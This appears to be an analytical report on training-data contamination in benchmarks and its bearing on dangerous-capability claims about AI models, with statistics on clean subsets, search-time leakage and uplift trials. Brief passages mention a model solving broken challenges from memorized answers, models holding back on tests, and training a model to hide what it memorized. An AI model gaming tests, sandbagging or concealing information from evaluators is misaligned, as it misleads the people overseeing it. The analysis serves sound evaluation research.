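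Whether the gain on unseen questions counts as inflation is debatable. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization because Olmo did not improve on TrueDetective, another test with detective stories. But Olmo scored close to chance on TrueDetective, so an improvement might not have shown. The semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like real programming skill. Wei and colleagues, who study how to correct contaminated scores, count such gains as generalization and leave them in the corrected scores.

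### Questions found with and without answers

Flagged items also differ in how much the training data could have helped a model answer them. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* separates items whose question alone appeared online from those whose question and answer appeared together. Its text mentions more than 20 models, though its main table lists 15.

The researchers searched the web for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the matching pages. Across six benchmarks, the matching page included the answer for 87% of the 6,310 flagged items. Including the answer in the search probably made such pages more likely to appear in the results.

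These are the detailed scores for the largest Llama 2 model:

| Benchmark | Clean | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| HellaSwag | 88.5 | 76.9 | 87.0 |
| ARC, challenge part | 45.6 | 54.2 | 57.7 |

On MMLU, all ten Llama models in this table scored lower on the question-only items than on the clean ones. The question-only items were probably harder, perhaps because people post a question without its answer when they can't solve it. Grouping them with the items whose answers also leaked would therefore hide part of any benefit from those answers.

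The HellaSwag and ARC results are much less certain. The question-only scores are all multiples of 1/26 on HellaSwag and 1/24 on ARC, which suggests groups of 26 and 24 items. The HellaSwag result is reversed in the main table, where the same model scores 77.3% on clean items and 84.6% on items with leaked answers. The Llama base models' scores on the leaked items there are multiples of 1/110, so the 7-point advantage probably rests on 110 items and is less than two standard errors from zero. The researchers say this advantage agrees with Meta's own Llama 2 analysis.

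The strongest sign of memorization comes from C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Yi 6B, a model trained on Chinese and English, scored 81.2% on questions with leaked answers and 67.2% on clean ones. Mistral 7B, which the researchers consider an English model, scored 46.1% and 47.2%. The leaked questions were no easier for Mistral, so difficulty alone is less likely to explain Yi's 14-point gap.

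### Averages that cancel out

Changes on individual questions can also cancel out within a benchmark, as they did for two compressed models on GSM8K. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in tests of methods for suppressing memorized answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, then sampled 50 answers to every question and compared the results with an uncontaminated model's. With a method called LNE-blocking, the two models' average scores differed by only 2.1 points. But the average difference per question was 18.8 points, because remaining memorization added 10.4 points to the overall average and excessive suppression removed 8.4.

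Without suppression, losses offset little of the gain from contamination. Higher scores on some questions added 35.2 points to the average, and lower scores on others removed 2.8. Chance could account for most of the 2.8, because two sets of samples from the same uncontaminated model differed by 4.1 points per question. The experiment shows that a small average difference can be misleading, but it does not show that contamination by itself often produces gains and losses that cancel out.

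### A validation study for a present-day model

A proper test of the subset comparison requires researchers to insert some test items at random and keep others out. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides most of this design. The team deleted 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert, then randomly assigned each test item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also inserted book passages and biographies. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with and without the insertions. All the inserted text together made up 0.016% of the larger training set, which had 500 billion tokens, and the team found no loss of general ability.

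Exact copies in an otherwise clean corpus are too easy a test for an overlap rule, because almost any rule would label them correctly. A validation study would also need partial copies, questions without answers, translations and semantic duplicates, each assigned at random. The items should be new and unpublished, or the zero-copy group may already be contaminated. Operators who don't know which items were inserted could then apply a developer's rule, and the researchers could measure a and b and compare the estimated inflation with the true inflation.

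The number of copies must fit the size of the training data. In the *Hubble* experiments, a text that appeared once in a small corpus affected the model more than the same text in a large one. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to 480 in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. The study should also cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where a few hundred examples make up a much larger share of the data.

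Training a second copy of a frontier model would be very expensive, but a developer could insert some random test items into the normal training run. Wei and colleagues proposed this "spiking" to calibrate memorization detectors. About ten inserted items were enough to calibrate one of their detectors for heavily repeated text, but the detectors did little better than guessing on items the model had seen once. Measuring a 4-point gap would still take thousands of items.

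Randomly inserting test items into a single model's training data also can't measure gains on items the model has not seen, because there is no uncontaminated model to compare with. To measure those gains, a developer could continue training two copies of a partly trained model, one with the test items and one without. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to make this practical, as Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments show, but the comparison would miss the effects of test items seen earlier in pre-training.

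## Whether these analyses can support dangerous-capability claims

Developers also use test scores to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. A dangerous-capability claim states that a model can or cannot give a certain kind of harmful help, and usually refers to a threshold that triggers extra safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and says the CB-2 judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

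Question sets supply only part of the evidence. On VCT, a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic also asked specialists to probe the model for help with each stage of weapon development (red teaming) and ran uplift trials, which measure how much people gain from using the model. Anthropic says the automated tests give some support to the CB-1 decision, but it would have chosen CB-1 by default unless there was compelling evidence against it. Checking VCT for overlap with the training data would therefore hardly have changed the decision.

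The cyber evidence has a similar mix. CyberGym tests models on reproducing 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on private simulated networks called cyber ranges.

### Three arguments from a score

Contamination is least of a problem when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold. If contamination only raises scores, the model would have scored even lower without it, so the developer doesn't need a clean subset.

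Low scores can still mislead for other reasons. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and below the older Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the grading rubric rewards, rather than to a real loss of ability. A model may also refuse, hold back or run out of time. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had failed to complete an outside tester's simulation of an industrial system within its token limit. By June, the UK institute had seen the model complete such a simulation, possibly the same one, in 3 of 10 attempts.

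To infer from a high score that a model has an ability, a developer has to rule out contamination or show that it is too small to matter. If Mythos 5 would only have matched the experts' score of 0.221 on VCT without contamination, it would have had to memorize about 44% of the questions to reach 0.56 (0.221 + 0.44 × 0.779 ≈ 0.56). That would be a lot of memorization, but Anthropic's description of the test doesn't mention an overlap check that would exclude it.

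Anthropic had described a "zero to one" moment in capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string. According to Zhang and colleagues, the research group Transluce then found that Claude 3.5 had solved broken challenges by giving memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overlap figures would have shown that contamination contributed significantly to the result. The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because success on broken challenges doesn't show how the model solved the working ones.

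A developer that claims a model's score is high only because of contamination must show that test questions were in the training data, that the model's correct answers depended on having seen them, and that the score would otherwise have been below the dangerous-capability threshold.

A mistake in this third argument is the most dangerous, because a developer that wrongly dismisses a high score may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Wrongly accepting a high score may lead the developer to add safeguards it didn't need. Developers normally want a high benchmark score to be genuine, but crossing a danger threshold can mean expensive safeguards and a delayed release, which gives them a reason to attribute the score to contamination.

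### A clean score too uncertain to use

Suppose a test of hazardous biology has 100 questions and a threshold of 60%. An overlap rule flags 70 of the questions as contaminated. The model answers 51 of the flagged questions correctly (73%) and 17 of the 30 clean ones (57%), for an overall score of 68%.

These results don't establish that contamination pushed the model over the threshold. The 95% interval for the clean score runs from about 39% to 74%, or from 37% to 75% using an exact binomial calculation, which suits small samples better. The model's true score on such questions could therefore be well below or well above 60%. The 16-point gap between the two groups is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it doesn't establish that contamination had any effect.

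The table shows how far the clean result would have to move, using the simpler formula.

| Correct answers out of 30 | Clean score | 95% interval | Position relative to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 22% to 58% | Below |
| 17 | 57% | 39% to 74% | Undecided |
| 23 | 77% | 62% to 92% | Above |

Any result from 13 to 22 correct answers is inconclusive. If the clean score stayed at 57%, the test would need about 850 clean questions for the whole interval to fall below the threshold. Even then, the clean questions might simply be harder than the flagged ones.

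The overall score would fall below 60% only if at least nine of the 51 correct answers to flagged questions depended on memorization. The developer could test for this by rewriting the flagged questions, as Anthropic did for CharXiv. Until it has that evidence, it should treat the model as possibly above the threshold.

### Small, saturated and restricted tests

Many dangerous-capability tests are smaller than this example. ExploitBench, in which models try to attack the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, covers 41 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's test of whether a model can get around DNA order screening covers ten pathogens. Splitting such a test into clean and flagged items would leave groups so small that only very large effects could be detected.

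The number of attempts can make a test look larger than it is. In Anthropic's Firefox test, a model makes five attempts to exploit the browser from each of 50 categories of crash, for a total of 250. But almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs. If the training data had contained a description of how to exploit them, nearly all the successes would have been contaminated. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models.

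A very high score makes the comparison useless. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in all ten trials. However these challenges were split, both subsets would have the same score, even if the model had memorized half the solutions. Anthropic left Cybench out of the June card because it no longer distinguishes between models.

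Restricting access to the questions makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outside researchers from searching public web data for them. A developer could publish the list of flagged items for an ordinary benchmark, but a list for a hazardous one might point readers to dangerous material online. Restricted questions can still leak through testing. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may store the questions testers send to its model and train later models on them.

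### When memory is the danger

On a mathematics test, a memorized answer gives a false impression of ability. But if the concern is that a model could pass on hazardous knowledge, what it has memorized may be what makes it dangerous. A model that learned a dangerous laboratory method from a published paper can explain it to a user, so removing every test question whose answer appears in that paper would make the model look safer than it is.

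It matters whether the model has memorized the underlying fact, which helps with new questions too, or only that the answer to question 12 is C, which is useless outside the test. An overlap rule can't reliably separate the two cases, because a match may come from a copy of the test or from the paper that the question writer used.

How much this distinction matters depends on the threshold. CB-1 concerns known weapons, so reproducing published knowledge counts toward it. For CB-2, the question in the June card is whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Recall isn't enough for that, so a high score that depends on it is much weaker evidence. The biology experts who tested Mythos Preview saw the same difference in its abilities, praising its summaries of the literature but saying it did not consistently produce new insights.

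Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym on the first try. All of them were already known, so the model might have remembered some from its training data, and the score alone doesn't show that it can discover new ones. A model that remembered known vulnerabilities could still help someone attack computers that lack the latest updates. The UK institute includes outdated software in its ranges because real networks often have it.

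Anthropic has better evidence for that ability. It reports that Mythos Preview found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in both open-source and closed-source programs. Nobody had described these flaws before, so the model can't have memorized descriptions of them.

### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test, even if they weren't in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, measured how often three Perplexity search agents did this. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

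A question was flagged if the agent retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets, whose address contained the benchmark's name. This happened for about 3% of questions, with rates from 1.0% to 4.2% depending on the agent and benchmark. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on the site had access controls, but other users had posted open copies. Some of these users had also removed the canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find test material and keep it out of training data.

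On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent scored over 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, and another scored 20 points higher. Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions. They report that accuracy on them fell by about 15%. It also fell for one agent on GPQA, where agents had scored no higher on flagged questions than on clean ones.

Blocking the source is a much better test than comparing two groups of questions, because the agent and the questions stay the same. A difference in scores therefore can't arise merely because the flagged questions were easier to begin with. The effect on the whole benchmark was small, however. If the 15% drop is in percentage points, it lowers the overall score by about half a point, since it applies to only 3% of the questions.

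The check for leaked pages was crude and covered only Hugging Face. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looked for the letters "hle" in the address, which also appear in words like "athlete". When the team allowed only pages from before each benchmark's release, scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, so later pages on other sites may also have leaked answers. The 3% figure also doesn't apply to every agent, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in the team's trials.

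Medical questions are closer to the biology tests in system cards. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that point to a benchmark or exam site, pages with the question's text or source, and pages with both question and answer. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions.

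The reported inflation is up to 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions without a suspicious search result (20.8%), so it is an EPG. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the difference comes from questions where the search returned only a suspicious address or the question's text. The gap between questions with and without a suspicious result is also about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

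Frequent leaks don't necessarily raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can't reach copies of the benchmark. A sandbox for dangerous-capability tests shouldn't remove too much, because a real attacker can also search the web. Finding and combining hazardous papers demonstrates a relevant ability, unlike finding the answer key. A developer could leave the papers available, block known copies of the test and inspect the search logs for other copies.

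### Who can check the split

When a developer keeps its training data secret, only that developer can fully check the split. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 30 developers and found usable overlap information for nine, of which four had released their training data and five had published their own analysis. They scored each developer 1 or 0 and did not judge the quality of its overlap method.

The count is also out of date. The survey appeared in 2025 but covers only models with results from before September 2024. For example, it lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having no analysis, but Anthropic has since published its SWE-bench screening for Mythos Preview. The survey therefore shows how rare disclosure was in 2024, but not how many developers disclose overlap now.

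Outsiders can search public collections of web text, as Infini-gram mini does for its online monitor. A match shows that a question was available to a developer's crawler, but not that it survived filtering and entered a particular model's training data. If there is no match, the question may still be in a private dataset.

Researchers can also prompt the model with questions about the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the benchmark's questions in their original order than in other orders. Zhang and colleagues warn that these methods often work only if the test appears many times in the training data, and that a developer could train its model not to reveal what it has memorized.

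For tests of hazardous capabilities, a trusted third party, such as a government institute that holds the questions, could inspect the developer's matches and confirm the clean score without publishing the questions or the training data. This check matters most when the developer argues that contamination explains a high score.

### Private tests, new tasks and human trials

Developers can avoid much of the contamination problem by testing models on material that was never public. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics use unpublished RNA sequences to test whether a model can predict how sequences behave and design better ones. Mythos 5's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the 57 people to whom Dyno had given the same task since 2018. Contamination is unlikely to explain this score, but the task covers only one step in biological design, and Anthropic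 describes success on it as necessary but insufficient for designing novel sequences.

Private cyber ranges test a longer chain of actions. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It never completed a similar range with basic defenses such as antivirus software. No people were defending either network, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do against a well-guarded company. Outsiders also have to trust the institute's account of its private test. Zhang and colleagues note this drawback for private tests in general.

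Tasks written after a model's training cutoff don't need to be kept secret, but they quickly become outdated because the next model may train on them. Saturation also limits how long they are useful, and Anthropic acknowledged in April that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgments.

Human trials measure the danger more directly. In the virology trial in Anthropic's April card, biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. The method was already public, so the model may have seen it in training. The trial is still valid because both groups could search for the method, and the comparison measures what the model added.

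Small trials have the same statistical weakness as small clean subsets. In June, Anthropic reported an exercise in which six teams used Mythos 5 to work on protecting rice from an engineered disease. Three teams included plant-disease specialists and three had general biologists. Two of the general teams outperformed all the specialist teams, which Anthropic calls its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. But if all six teams had been equally good, general teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five. And because no team worked without the model, the exercise can't show whether the model made the teams equal or they would have been equal without it.

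*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, which had no safety classifiers to block their answers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

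Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, but this difference narrowly missed significance. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

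The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the models helped. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Fewer succeeded, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, although this analysis was exploratory.

The results of Hong and colleagues' trial weaken the argument that a high benchmark score implies real-world danger, even if the benchmark is perfectly clean. The team chose models that did well on biology tests such as VCT, yet participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences from them and rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The team warns against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users are improving. The trial also tested novices, whereas Anthropic found in its 2026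 chemistry exercises that people with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5.
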